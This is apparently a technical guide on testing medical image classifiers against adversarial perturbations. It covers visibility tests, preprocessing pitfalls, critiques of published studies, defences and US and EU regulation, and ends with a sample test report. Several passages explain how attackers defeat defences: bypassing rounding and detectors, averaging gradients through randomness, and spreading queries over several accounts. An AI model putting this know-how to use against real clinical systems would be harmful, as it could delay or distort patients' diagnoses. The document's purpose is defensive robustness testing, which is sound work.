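Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels to a nearly flat area, where the original standard deviation is 1, gives an SSIM of about 0.71. The same noise gives 0.99 in a textured area with a standard deviation of 30. Averaging SSIM over the whole image can therefore hide a visible disturbance in the dark background. Bortsova and colleagues point out that no SSIM value is accepted as the threshold below which a change becomes visible, and that no numerical measure captures human vision perfectly.

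Grey levels also depend on the display. CT scanners record tissue density in Hounsfield units, and radiologists choose which range of densities to spread over the screen's grey levels, a step called windowing. In a typical brain window 80 units wide, a change of 5 units shifts a pixel by 16 of the screen's 256 grey levels. In a lung window 1,500 units wide, the same change shifts it by less than one. A perturbation that is invisible in one window may be easy to see in another, so readers in a visibility test should be free to adjust the display as they do at work.

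In a blinded test, readers see perturbed and unperturbed images in random order and say whether each one is perturbed. A reader who judges 100 images, half of them perturbed, needs at least 59 correct answers to do better than guessing at the usual 5% significance level. A lower score doesn't prove that the perturbation is invisible, since a reader with a true accuracy of about 65% could still get only 55 right. The readers should see one image at a time, because a radiologist at work has no clean copy for comparison.

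### What reaches the classifier

A weak result may mean that the perturbation never reached the classifier intact. The software between the stored file and the network can alter it in several ways:

| Processing step | What can happen to the perturbation |
|---|---|
| Conversion from 4,096 brightness levels to 256 | A perturbation scaled for 256 levels is 16 times too weak if the script adds it before conversion |
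| Windowing | Pixels outside the chosen range become pure black or white, and changes to them disappear |
| Inversion | Some DICOM files store white as zero, so a later inversion reverses every change |
| Resizing | Shrinking 2,000 × 3,000 pixels to 299 × 299 averages about 67 pixels into one, which weakens independent pixel changes about eightfold |
| JPEG compression | Rounding removes much of the fine detail in each block of 8 × 8 pixels |

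Processing an image before it reaches the classifier can remove part of the perturbation. If the clinic's own software performs that step, an attacker who adds the perturbation beforehand will also lose part of it. But a step that only the test script performs, such as saving the perturbed images as JPEG files, is a fault in the test that makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

The script can detect most of these problems by comparing the arrays that enter the network with and without the perturbation and returning the largest and root-mean-square differences. If the tester sent a perturbation of 5.45 grey levels and only 0.34 arrived, someone probably forgot to scale it for 4,096 levels. The two differences contain no patient information when averaged over the test set.

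### When a larger perturbation makes no difference

Testing several budgets is another check. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting accuracy without an attack, confirming that the attack's success rate rises with the budget, and increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every image. At very high distortion, accuracy should fall to that of random guessing.

A universal perturbation's fooling rate can level off earlier without anything being wrong. If the perturbation makes the classifier put every image in a balanced two-class test in one class, accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing, and the fooling rate stops near 50%. The rates for each class show whether this has happened. A curve that stays near zero at every budget suggests that the perturbation isn't reaching the classifier or that the attack code is broken. A curve that is already high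 at the smallest budget may mean that the attack is very strong, or that the classifier was wrong before the attack.

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) published such a curve in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. They applied seven attacks to four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, using four public medical collections and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They built each attack on one network and tested it on every network of the same family, which produced 3,500 combinations. The correlation between success rate and image distortion ranged from −0.11 to 0.03 across the three distortion measures. They concluded that the two are largely independent, so a test should report both.

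However, they started with ImageNet weights and ran the networks "without fine-tuning". The 1,000 outputs of an ImageNet network don't include any of the diagnoses in these collections. Replacing the last layer with one output per diagnosis doesn't help until someone trains the new layer, because its weights start out random. The paper doesn't explain how they matched the outputs to diagnoses.

Curl and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the network misclassified the perturbed image. Even without an attack, a network that guesses evenly is wrong 89% of the time with nine tissue types, 86% with seven skin diagnoses and 80% with five retinal grades. An untrained network may favour one class instead of guessing evenly, so its real error rate could be higher or lower. Accuracy on the unperturbed images would show how many of the "successes" were already misclassified before the attack,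 but the paper doesn't report it.

The results fit this explanation. When the attacker lacked the target's weights, the average success rate on convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget grew 16-fold. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, which used networks trained on medical images, the AUC on eye images fell from 0.72 to 0.34 as the PGD budget grew only sixfold. On the CheXpert X-rays, Curl and colleagues' attacks on transformers succeeded 100% of the time with or without the target's weights. A network that got every X-ray wrong before the attack would produce the same result.

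The attacks had some effect, because access to the weights raised the success rate on convolutional networks to between 93.1% and 94.1%. Those rates were already so high at the smallest budget that they had little room to rise. A success rate that hardly changes with the budget can't correlate strongly with distortion, which depends mainly on the budget. The near-zero correlation therefore follows from the flat curves and is little evidence of how a trained medical classifier would respond to larger perturbations. Reporting distortion alongside success is still good practice.

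### Why a failed attack proves little

If an attack succeeds, outperforms its controls and stays within the perturbation budget, the classifier is vulnerable to an attacker with the same access, whether the tester built the perturbation from photographs, noise or scans. A failed attack shows only that the perturbation tested didn't work.

A failed attack is especially weak evidence that a classifier is robust when the tester had no medical data. In the 18 targeted tests by Minagi and colleagues, attacks built from ImageNet photographs beat those built from medical images only three times, each time by less than one percentage point. Where the ImageNet attacks did poorly, attacks built from medical images fooled the same classifiers almost every time.

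A rough calculation shows how little a failure should change a tester's mind. The photograph attack did badly in five of the 18 tests, so suppose it misses a vulnerable classifier 28% of the time and always fails against a robust one. A tester who is 90% sure that a classifier is vulnerable and then sees the attack fail should still be about 71% sure:

(0.90 × 0.28) / (0.90 × 0.28 + 0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.71

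A success would raise the figure to 100%. The 28% comes from three networks in one study and the 90% is an assumption, but any similar values would also produce the imbalance.

If the two attacks were independent, a second failure would lower the figure to about 41%. But similar attacks often fail together, as the attacks using both collections of photographs did when the target was melanoma on VGG16. A different kind of attack adds more information than repeating the first with new photographs.

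The tester should also combine the results of the attacks for each image. If two attacks each change 40% of the answers, the share of vulnerable patients could be from 40% to 80%, depending on how many patients are affected by both. Before it deletes the individual results, the script can count the patients whose answer changes under at least one attack.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the same code has already succeeded against a vulnerable classifier. The evidence is stronger still if the hospital has also run attacks that are fitted to its own scans and account for any defence the vendor has added.

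## Choosing and testing defences

A vendor whose classifier fails a robustness test can retrain the model, filter images before they reach it, or make them harder to tamper with in transit. The tester then has to rebuild the attacks against the defended system. A perturbation made for the old model may fail on a new version simply because its weights have changed, and an attacker would soon get around that.

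### Retraining on perturbed images

Hirano and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, showing the classifier perturbed images with their correct labels. They worked with Inception V3 and repeated these steps five times:

1. Build ten universal perturbations against the current model, using the training images.
2. Leave a random half of the training images unchanged and add one of the ten perturbations, picked at random, to each of the others.
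3. Train the model for five more passes through this mixed set.
4. Build a new universal perturbation against the retrained model.
5. Measure its effect on the test images.

Step 4 is what makes the measurement fair, because the new perturbation is fitted to the new weights. These were the fooling rates of untargeted attacks:

| Task | Before | After five rounds | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
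| Retinal OCT | 70.2% | 13.1% | About 40% of normal retinas classified as diabetic macular edema |
| Chest X-ray | 81.7% | 46.7% | Most images classified as "no pneumonia" |
| Skin lesions | 92.2% | 82.1% | Most images classified as melanoma |

Only half of the test X-rays showed pneumonia. If nearly all the changed answers went from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia", a fooling rate of 46.7% means that the attack still hid more than nine in ten pneumonia findings. The 35-point fall in the fooling rate may therefore not have made patients with pneumonia any safer.

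On skin images, the dominant class was actinic keratosis after the third round, benign keratosis after the fourth and melanoma after the fifth. Retraining seems to have blocked one direction at a time while the algorithm found another.

Retraining worked better against targeted attacks, which had half the budget on skin images and X-rays. Their success rate fell from about 95% to the no-attack baseline for CNV (25%) and pneumonia (50%). For melanoma it fell to about 30%, three times the baseline, and the model still classified 30% of moles as melanoma. All three targets were diseases, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would stop a targeted attack that hides disease, which is the threat in the triage example.

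Accuracy on unperturbed images did not fall, but the method needed a lot of computation. For the skin images, building ten perturbations takes up to 15 passes each through 7,000 images, or up to 1,050,000 image visits per round, compared with 35,000 for the retraining itself.

### Adversarial training

A network may learn to ignore ten particular patterns without becoming robust to others. Full adversarial training computes a fresh perturbation for every image each time the network sees it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

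min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss L for image x with diagnosis y. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower that worst-case loss, averaged (E) over the training images. In practice, PGD does the inner search and ordinary training adjusts the weights. With ten PGD steps, each weight update needs about 11 gradient computations instead of one.

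Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Suppose a faint texture helps to separate benign from malignant lesions but changes pixel values by only one grey level. An attacker who can change each pixel by two grey levels can erase or reverse the texture, so adversarial training teaches the network to ignore it, even in images that nobody has attacked. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, collected public classifiers of everyday photographs. The defended classifiers averaged 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.0% for the undefended ones. On ImageNet the averages were 71.7% and 75.8%. The two groups contain different architectures, so the defences don't account for the whole gap.

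In early tests on classifiers of CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI, adversarial training recovered much of the accuracy lost to small perturbations but less of that lost to larger ones. When the perturbations used in training were too large, the networks did not learn at all. In pathology, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues reported in 2022 that vision transformers withstood attacks far better than convolutional networks, but the universal perturbation of Wang, Yang and colleagues later left a pathology transformer performing little better than chance.

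Adversarial training can give uneven results, as a more recent benchmark shows. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) trained five networks on 2,637 images to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, and tested them on 660. For adversarial training they used ten-step PGD at ε = 2/255, and they attacked the networks at 4/255. The table gives accuracy, with the adversarially trained networks in the last four columns.

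| Network | Standard training, no attack | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| ResNet50 | 88.9% | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.15% |

With standard training, the strongest attack reduced ConvNeXt's accuracy to 12.7% and that of the others to 0.3% or less. The ConvNeXt row is the best medical result here. Accuracy falls steadily as the attacks get stronger. The defence lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 5.5 points, or about 36 extra mistakes in 660 images, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many of those mistakes were missed cancers.

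Three of the other rows contain suspicious results. ResNet50 scored 60.2% on unperturbed images and 82.7% on images attacked with FGSM. A competent attacker can always leave an image alone, so accuracy under attack should never exceed accuracy without one. One possible cause is label leaking. The attack uses the correct diagnosis to compute its perturbation, and a network trained on such images can learn to infer the diagnosis from the perturbation. Another possible cause is a mismatch in how the test code prepared the two sets of images. EfficientNet-B2 scored 46.5%, lower than the roughly 55% it would get by calling every lesion benign, so something had gone wrong before any attack.

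Neethunath and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt's design makes it easier to defend and that networks built for mobile devices are fragile. However, they trained each network only once, and some of that training apparently failed, so the evidence is too weak to rank the networks. Their results do show that adversarial training can protect a medical classifier reasonably well, and that a vendor's claim to have used it is weak evidence that a model is robust.

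### Gradient masking and attacks built for the defence

MobileNetV2 still classified 66% of images correctly under FGSM, but only one image in 660 under the strongest attack. A vendor who tested only with FGSM would have overstated the model's robustness.

Some defences defeat PGD without making the classifier more robust, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose a vendor rounds each pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classification. As a pixel brightens, the network's output changes only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD leaves the starting image unchanged. Images that the classifier gets wrong are still only a few grey levels away from the original.

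It can also arise by accident. In a two-class network, let m be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope with respect to m is

−1 / (1 + eᵐ)

If training raises m to 200, the slope of the loss is about −10⁻⁸⁷, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. An attacker can avoid this problem by lowering m directly instead of raising the loss.

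The rounding defence is just as easy to get past. The attacker rounds the pixels when running the network forwards but skips the rounding when computing gradients, which are still accurate enough to guide the attack. If a defence adds random noise or random resizing, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws. Attacks tailored to a particular defence are called adaptive attacks, and both Hirano and colleagues and Neethunath and colleagues note that they have broken many published defences.

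Several results suggest masking:

- FGSM succeeds more often than PGD.
- A query search, which needs no gradients, beats PGD within the same budget.
- A perturbation built on a substitute model works better than one built with the real weights.

AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, catches many cases. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one searches for the nearest class boundary, and one tries square patches at random positions without using gradients. Neethunath and colleagues ran only the first PGD version and the square patches. The second PGD version divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so it can't run on a classifier with two classes. Testing a "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" model therefore requires replacing part of the set, for instance with PGD on the raw score difference.

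No fixed set of attacks can cover every defence, so the tester needs a description of the defence, code that computes gradients through it, and time to write an attack for it. If the attack uses a universal perturbation, the tester needs to run the entire algorithm that generates the perturbation with the defence switched on.

### Detecting perturbed images

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and flags suspicious images for a person to read. Most detectors use the network's internal activations. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma et al., 2021) reports that simple detectors of this kind separated attacked from ordinary medical images with an AUC above 98%. The attacks pushed the activations well outside their normal range.

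Those attacks were designed to fool the classifier only. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its suspicion score D to the quantity that the attack minimises:

L(θ, x + δ, c) + λ · D(x + δ)

Here c is the class the attacker wants and λ is the weight given to avoiding detection. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors with attacks like this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Satisfying both terms is harder for the attacker and may require a larger perturbation, but a detector's published AUC does not measure how much larger.

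Even without an adaptive attacker, a detector with an AUC of 98% catches only about 72% of attacked images when its threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary ones, assuming the suspicion scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. At that threshold, a department that takes 300 X-rays a day would get three false alarms daily, perhaps for years without a single attack, and staff would soon stop checking the alarms.

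The detector is more useful against a universal perturbation that reaches every image, because the share of flagged images would jump from 1% to 72%, which would be easy to notice. In a test of the whole system, an attack on one image should count as a success only if the answer changes and the detector doesn't flag the image. The tester should report the false alarm rate alongside the attack success rate. An attacker who only wants to put the classifier out of use could trigger the detector deliberately.

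### Cleaning the image first

Purification means trying to remove the perturbation before classification. The simplest methods blur or compress the image, and more elaborate ones pass it through a neural network that rebuilds a plausible clean version. Blurring works against fine patterns, such as those produced by changing only the high frequencies of a medical image, an attack included in Neethunath and colleagues' survey. An attacker who expects blurring uses broad stripes instead, like the cosine waves in Koga and Takemoto's query search.

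An attacker facing a purifier that rebuilds the image can treat the purifier and classifier as one network and compute gradients through both. If the purifier has no usable gradient, the attacker can use the same trick as for rounding. A test in which the purifier removes a perturbation made before the purifier was added is therefore very weak evidence that the defence works.

Purifiers can also harm patients whose images nobody has attacked. Hirano and colleagues note that reconstruction leaves artefacts that cause misclassifications. A network trained to produce typical chest X-rays might also smooth away a small nodule because nodules are atypical. The hospital should run the purifier on unperturbed images with known findings and check that sensitivity does not fall, especially for small lesions.

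### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Adversarial training, detection and purification can each fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The system adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common answer. If the top answer has probability p among the noisy copies of a two-class problem, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

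R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows everything about the system.

The difficulty in medical imaging is that the guaranteed radius R is small. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.25 already makes an image very grainy. If 99% of the noisy copies get the same answer, R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Spread evenly over a 299 × 299 image, a change of that size is half a grey level per pixel. The universal perturbations that fooled the chest X-ray classifiers had an L2 norm of up to 1,630 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is 6.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, or eleven times R. To cover a perturbation that large with the same 99% agreement, σ would have to be about 2.7, far more than the whole range from black to white.

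More copies increase R only a little. Because the system estimates p from a sample, it has to use a cautious lower bound. With 1,000 copies that all agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence gives R = 0.62. With 100,000 it gives R = 0.95, but classifying them at 200 a second takes more than eight minutes per image. The network also has to be trained on noisy images to recognise anything in them, and this training reduces its accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues describe such provable defences as often impractical because of the computation they require.

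An attacker can get around the guarantee only by leaving the region it covers, either with a larger perturbation or with a different kind of change, such as a patch. A certificate also shows only that the answer won't change within that region, so the answer may still be wrong. Smoothing could still suit a threat model with a very small budget. A hospital can compute R for each of its own scans on site and send back only the share of scans for which R exceeds the budget.

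### Secrecy and other design choices

A vendor can also try to keep the training images or the model weights from attackers. Keeping the images secret has little effect if the attacker has the weights, since photographs can be used in place of the training images. Withholding the weights is more effective because attacks built on substitute models are generally weaker. Hirano and colleagues nevertheless doubt that closed medical models are realistic. Medical images are scarce, so institutions need to collaborate and start from published networks. An attacker can also still learn from a closed model's outputs.

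A vendor might also keep quiet about its defences. Fenaux and colleagues measured what that is worth by running nine attacks with substitutes and targets drawn from 181 models. Attackers did best when the substitute matched the target, defended against defended and undefended against undefended:

| Target | Best choice of substitute | Extra loss of accuracy from choosing correctly, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
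|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 49 points | 25 points |
| Defended | Defended | 5 points | 2 points |

They conclude that concealing whether a model has a defence can improve its security. On average, an attacker who wrongly assumes a model is defended loses 25 to 49 points, while one who wrongly assumes it is undefended loses only 2 to 5. Concealment therefore mostly protects vendors whose models have no defence, and a hospital choosing a product has good reason to insist on knowing whether it has one. An attacker can also build one perturbation from a defended substitute and one from an undefended substitute, then try both. All the models classified everyday photographs, so these gaps may differ for scans.

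The value of secrecy also depends on how easily a vendor can replace the secret. A hospital can change a leaked password or signing key the same day, but replacing a leaked classifier requires retraining and retesting. If the new version starts from the same public network, perturbations built on the old one may still transfer. Secrecy also keeps researchers from finding weaknesses before attackers do. A workable compromise is to give the weights to testers under contract but withhold them from the public, which also protects the training patients from membership inference. Testers should assume that the weights will leak.

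Design choices inside the network offer less protection. Medical pretraining did not protect the pathology networks from universal perturbations. Training from random weights at best weakened the photograph attack, and it made the skin classifier less accurate. Hirano and colleagues suggest that shallower networks such as VGG16 are somewhat more robust, though part of their evidence is the misleading 50% fooling rate on chest X-rays. They consider switching to them a limited remedy.

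### Protecting images on their way to the classifier

If nobody can alter the image, the classifier's weakness matters less. Encrypted transfer between the scanner and the PACS stops a device on the cable from reading or changing images, but they can still be altered after they arrive. A digital signature can reveal those later changes too. The scanner computes a hash of the pixels and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed by one grey level. The DICOM standard supports such signatures.

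An image's signature has to be verified where the classifier receives the image. If the PACS verifies the signature and then sends the image on unprotected, an attacker can alter it between the PACS and the classifier. Legitimate processing, such as lossy compression or resizing, also breaks the signature, so either the classifier must receive the original file or each processing step must sign its output. Signing at each step adds keys that an attacker could steal.

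Neither measure helps if the perturbation enters before signing. Images perturbed by malware on the scanner workstation, a patch on a camera lens, or the clinic itself will all have valid signatures. This applies to the insurance fraud cases, where the person who profits from the altered image is the one who signs it.

| Safeguard | Perturbation added after signing | Perturbation added before signing |
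|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transfer | Stops changes on the cable, not in the archive | No effect |
| Signature checked at the classifier | Detects it | No effect |
| Access control | Keeps out some intruders | Keeps out some intruders, not a dishonest clinic |
| Query limits | Hinder attacks that learn from answers | Same |
| Monitoring the mix of answers | Detects a universal perturbation | Detects a universal perturbation |
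| Independent human reading | Can catch the wrong answer | Can catch the wrong answer |

Query limits take little effort to add and work well against searches that need up to two million answers. Fenaux and colleagues say proper limits can counter most query attacks. An attacker can easily evade a per-account limit by using several accounts, so the service should also look for near copies of scans. A search submits the same scans thousands of times with slight changes. Returning only a label instead of confidence scores slows the search further. Query limits do not stop perturbations built on a substitute model.

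### Watching for a sudden dominant class

A universal perturbation usually pushes most images into one class, which the hospital can notice without diagnosis labels. In the triage example, the service normally marks one X-ray in ten as urgent, so the chance that none of n consecutive X-rays is marked urgent is 0.9ⁿ. For 100 X-rays, this is about 1 in 38,000. At 300 X-rays a day, an alarm after 100 consecutive X-rays without an urgent flag would catch the intruder's device within a working day and go off by mistake about once in three and a half years. Real departments are less regular than this model, because emergencies cluster and weekends differ, so the hospital should set the threshold from its own records.

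An attacker can avoid the alarm by perturbing only a few images. The device on the cable would then have to select which images to perturb, and it would delay far fewer patients. The clinic that alters a handful of borderline cases would never show up in the statistics behind the alarm.

A fixed perturbation also shows up in the average image. If a pixel varies between patients by 50 grey levels, its average over 2,500 X-rays is accurate to about 50/√2,500 = 1 grey level. A perturbation with a typical size of 5.45 levels would stand out in the difference between this month's average and last month's, provided it is in the same place in every image. This is only arithmetic, and changes in patients or equipment would blur the comparison, but the check takes almost no effort.

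A more direct check is to send a known test image from the scanner workstation every day and compare the pixels that reach the classifier with the original. This would detect a device that alters every image, but not one programmed to recognise test images and leave them unchanged.

### Human readers and the ACR/SIIM guidance

Human reading works as a safeguard only if it is independent. The classifier's answer may sway a radiologist who sees it first, and a radiologist who reads only the flagged images never sees the missed cases. To limit the extra reading, a hospital can have someone read a random sample without seeing the classifier's answers. If a perturbation hides 70% of pneumonias, the first ten pneumonia cases in the sample will almost certainly include several that the classifier missed.

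The main professional guidance in the United States is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of 2026, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). It does not mention adversarial perturbations or digital signatures, but much of what it recommends would help against such perturbations. It recommends that practices encrypt data in transit and in storage, restrict access to approved networks, devices and users, and keep auditable logs of the data that AI systems use. It also recommends that they record when doctors reject an AI result and decide in advance who may switch a system off. The American College of Radiology presents local testing before deployment, monitoring for drift and rules for stopping as core tasks for sites that adopt AI.

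A hospital that already monitors its classifier for drift can use the same data to catch attacks, but it has to check the data daily and separately for each scanner. Drift is a gradual loss of performance, for instance after a change of scanner, so a monthly report is frequent enough to find it. An attack would be abrupt and might last a day. Records of how often radiologists overrule the classifier also help. If they normally overrule 5% of its answers and the rate jumps to 30% on images from one machine, someone should inspect that machine's connection.

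The practice parameter is separate from the cybersecurity guidance that the two societies endorsed in August 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, the guidance replaces a 2019 practice parameter and recommends firewalls, disabling unused ports and allowing only approved applications to run. The last two would make it harder to install malware on a scanner workstation, where an attacker could perturb images before they are signed. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), one of the guidance's authors warns about USB sticks and DICOM discs, which can carry malware past all three safeguards. Another author, Po-Hao Chen, says in the same article that nobody has published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. Hospitals therefore have to choose safeguards without knowing how often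 such attacks happen, which is a reason to prefer those that also protect against ransomware and theft.

### Defences that need no patient data

Encryption, signatures, access control, query limits, daily test images, blurring and compression need no patient data. A hospital can monitor the mix of the model's answers using counts that never leave the site. It can also set a detector's threshold on site by running the detector on its own scans and recording only the share it flags.

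Adversarial training, retraining on universal perturbations and the noise training for smoothing all need labelled medical images. Photographs can supply the perturbations, but the model must still be trained on scans with known diagnoses. An outside tester without patient data can therefore find the weakness but can't fix it. The vendor must do that, or a hospital that retrains the model on its own premises, and the retrained model will retain some information about the patients whose images were used.

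A partial workaround is to start from a network that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet. Developers can download one from RobustBench, the public collection where Fenaux and colleagues got their defended models, and fine-tune it on medical images in the ordinary way. How much robustness remains depends on how far the weights move during fine-tuning. The developer can get a first indication by attacking the network with photographs before and after fine-tuning, and the hospital can then measure the new perturbation on its own scans.

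## What regulators ask for and what a test report can claim

Regulators in the United States and the European Union list adversarial perturbations among the risks of AI, but leave vendors to decide how to test for them and what result is good enough.

### The United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the binding rule. It applies to any medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers even a device with a USB port able to connect, so a cloud triage service that it regulates as a device would be covered. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list all the software components.

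FDA's detailed advice is in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which it issued in final form on 3 February. The advice is not binding, but much of it applies to adversarial perturbations. FDA recommends that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker can alter the data passing through them, so a vendor who follows the advice has to consider an attacker who perturbs images in transit. FDA also wants a separate analysis of attacks that could harm many patients at once, as a universal perturbation would.

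The lack of documented perturbation attacks on hospitals doesn't justify skipping the test. FDA says the likelihood of a cyberattack can't be estimated from past incidents, so manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. If a tester exploits one, the agency expects attackers to become better able to do so over the device's life.

FDA recommends several kinds of security test, including penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the product. The test report should describe the testers' expertise and independence, the test's scope, duration and methods, and the findings. If an outside team ran the test, the manufacturer should submit the team's original report and explain any decision not to fix a problem. A hospital's adversarial test could reach FDA as one of these outside reports.

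In a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, FDA addresses perturbations more directly by listing "model evasion", in which attackers craft or modify inputs to make a model misclassify them. FDA says manufacturers should explain why their security tests suit the model's risks and should run at least fuzz and penetration tests. To counter evasion, it suggests adversarial training and strict input checks, and it asks manufacturers to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy.

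A vendor could do both of these tests and still miss the weakness. Fuzz testing feeds malformed files to a program to see whether it fails. A perturbed X-ray is a valid file with ordinary pixel values, so the program would accept it and return a wrong answer without reporting an error. A penetration test would find the problem only if its scope included perturbations, and a team that specialises in passwords and open ports might not compute the gradients often used to create them. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* mentions AAMI CR515:2025, an industry document with detailed guidance on threat models for machine-learning devices, which could help a vendor set the scope.

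The draft's current status is less clear. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, which is for documents FDA intends to publish "as resources permit". That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. Two days later, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was a priority for fiscal 2027. That guidance may be the final version of the draft or a different document, so vendors should check the draft's status before citing it.

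### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

An AI system that is a medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Medical Device Regulation generally requires this for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the requirement would apply to the triage service.

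Article 15 does not apply to medical devices yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties. The new date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover is 2 August 2028, which should be the date for medical devices. However, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of the group to which these duties apply directly. If that proposal becomes law, Article 15 would affect them only through further rules under device law.

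Until then, vendors have to comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. It requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the protection that the software needs against unauthorised access. It doesn't mention adversarial examples, but an assessor could reasonably argue that the state of the art now includes testing for them, since researchers have published such attacks on medical classifiers for years.

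Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that clearly covers the intruder on the cable. But a clinic that perturbs its own X-rays before sending them to an insurer's classifier is an authorised user, so a vendor might argue that the article doesn't cover this kind of fraud.

### No fixed method, budget or pass mark

Neither FDA's testing recommendations nor the two EU laws prescribe an attack algorithm, a perturbation budget or a maximum fooling rate. The AI Act requires vendors to test against metrics and thresholds they defined in advance, and its Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. In its draft, FDA asks for clinically justified success criteria set in advance, but it does so for studies of ordinary performance. A vendor could therefore choose a lenient threshold and pass its own test. A hospital can prevent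 this by writing a stricter threshold into the purchase contract.

The rules also don't settle whether a regulator would accept a test done without patient data. Building the perturbation from photographs is easy to justify, because many real attackers would also lack patient images. Measuring the effect only on photographs or generated X-rays would be much harder to defend. FDA's draft recommends that the images used to validate a device represent its intended patients and be independent of the training images, for example by coming from different hospitals.

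On-site evaluation can meet both recommendations. The draft also asks for the names of the clinical sites, the sample size, and results with confidence intervals, all of which a hospital can supply without releasing an image. FDA might still want to verify the results, so the hospital should keep a list of the images on site. An auditor can then rerun the test even though the script deleted the individual answers. A vendor can ask for feedback on the plan in advance through FDA's Q-Submission Program.

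### What the public can see

FDA publishes a summary of most devices it authorises. The draft recommends that an AI device's summary state how the device uses AI, what type of model it contains, which data the manufacturer used to develop and validate it, how certain its predictions are, and how the manufacturer will update it. This list does not include adversarial test results, and manufacturers may leave out trade secrets and confidential business information.

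A vendor may have done adversarial testing even if the summary doesn't mention it. A hospital should ask the vendor for the penetration test report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and check whether the testers computed perturbations. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of devices, so a triage program normally wouldn't have one.

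### A model report for the triage service

The following report covers the elements FDA expects from a penetration test and adds what an adversarial test needs. The hospital and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Triage classifier, version 3.2; hashes of the model, perturbations and script recorded before the test |
| Testers | Two outside specialists with no role in development; 15 working days |
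| Threat model | An intruder between the X-ray machine and the archive adds one fixed array to every image so that urgent cases wait |
| Out of scope | Perturbations computed for each image; changes to the classifier's answers |
| Access | Real weights, used at the vendor's premises; for one attack, only a substitute model trained on public X-rays |
| Images used to build | 100,000 photographs, half from each predicted class; public X-rays for the substitute attack; 1,000 of the hospital's X-rays, used on site, for a third attack |
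| Budget | L∞ norm of 2 or 4 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale, added at full image size before any processing |
| Images used to measure | One X-ray from each of 2,000 consecutive adult patients, none used to build a perturbation |
| Control | The photograph-based perturbation with its pixels shuffled before enlargement |
| Visibility | Three radiologists, shown one image at a time, judged 49, 53 and 57 of 100 correctly at 4 grey levels |
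| Defences | None in the classifier; an alarm after 100 consecutive X-rays without an urgent flag |
| Pass mark, set in advance | No attack removes more than 10% of urgent flags |

Without an attack, the classifier marked 200 of the 2,000 X-rays urgent. The hospital withholds counts from 1 to 10, so the last column sometimes gives only a limit.

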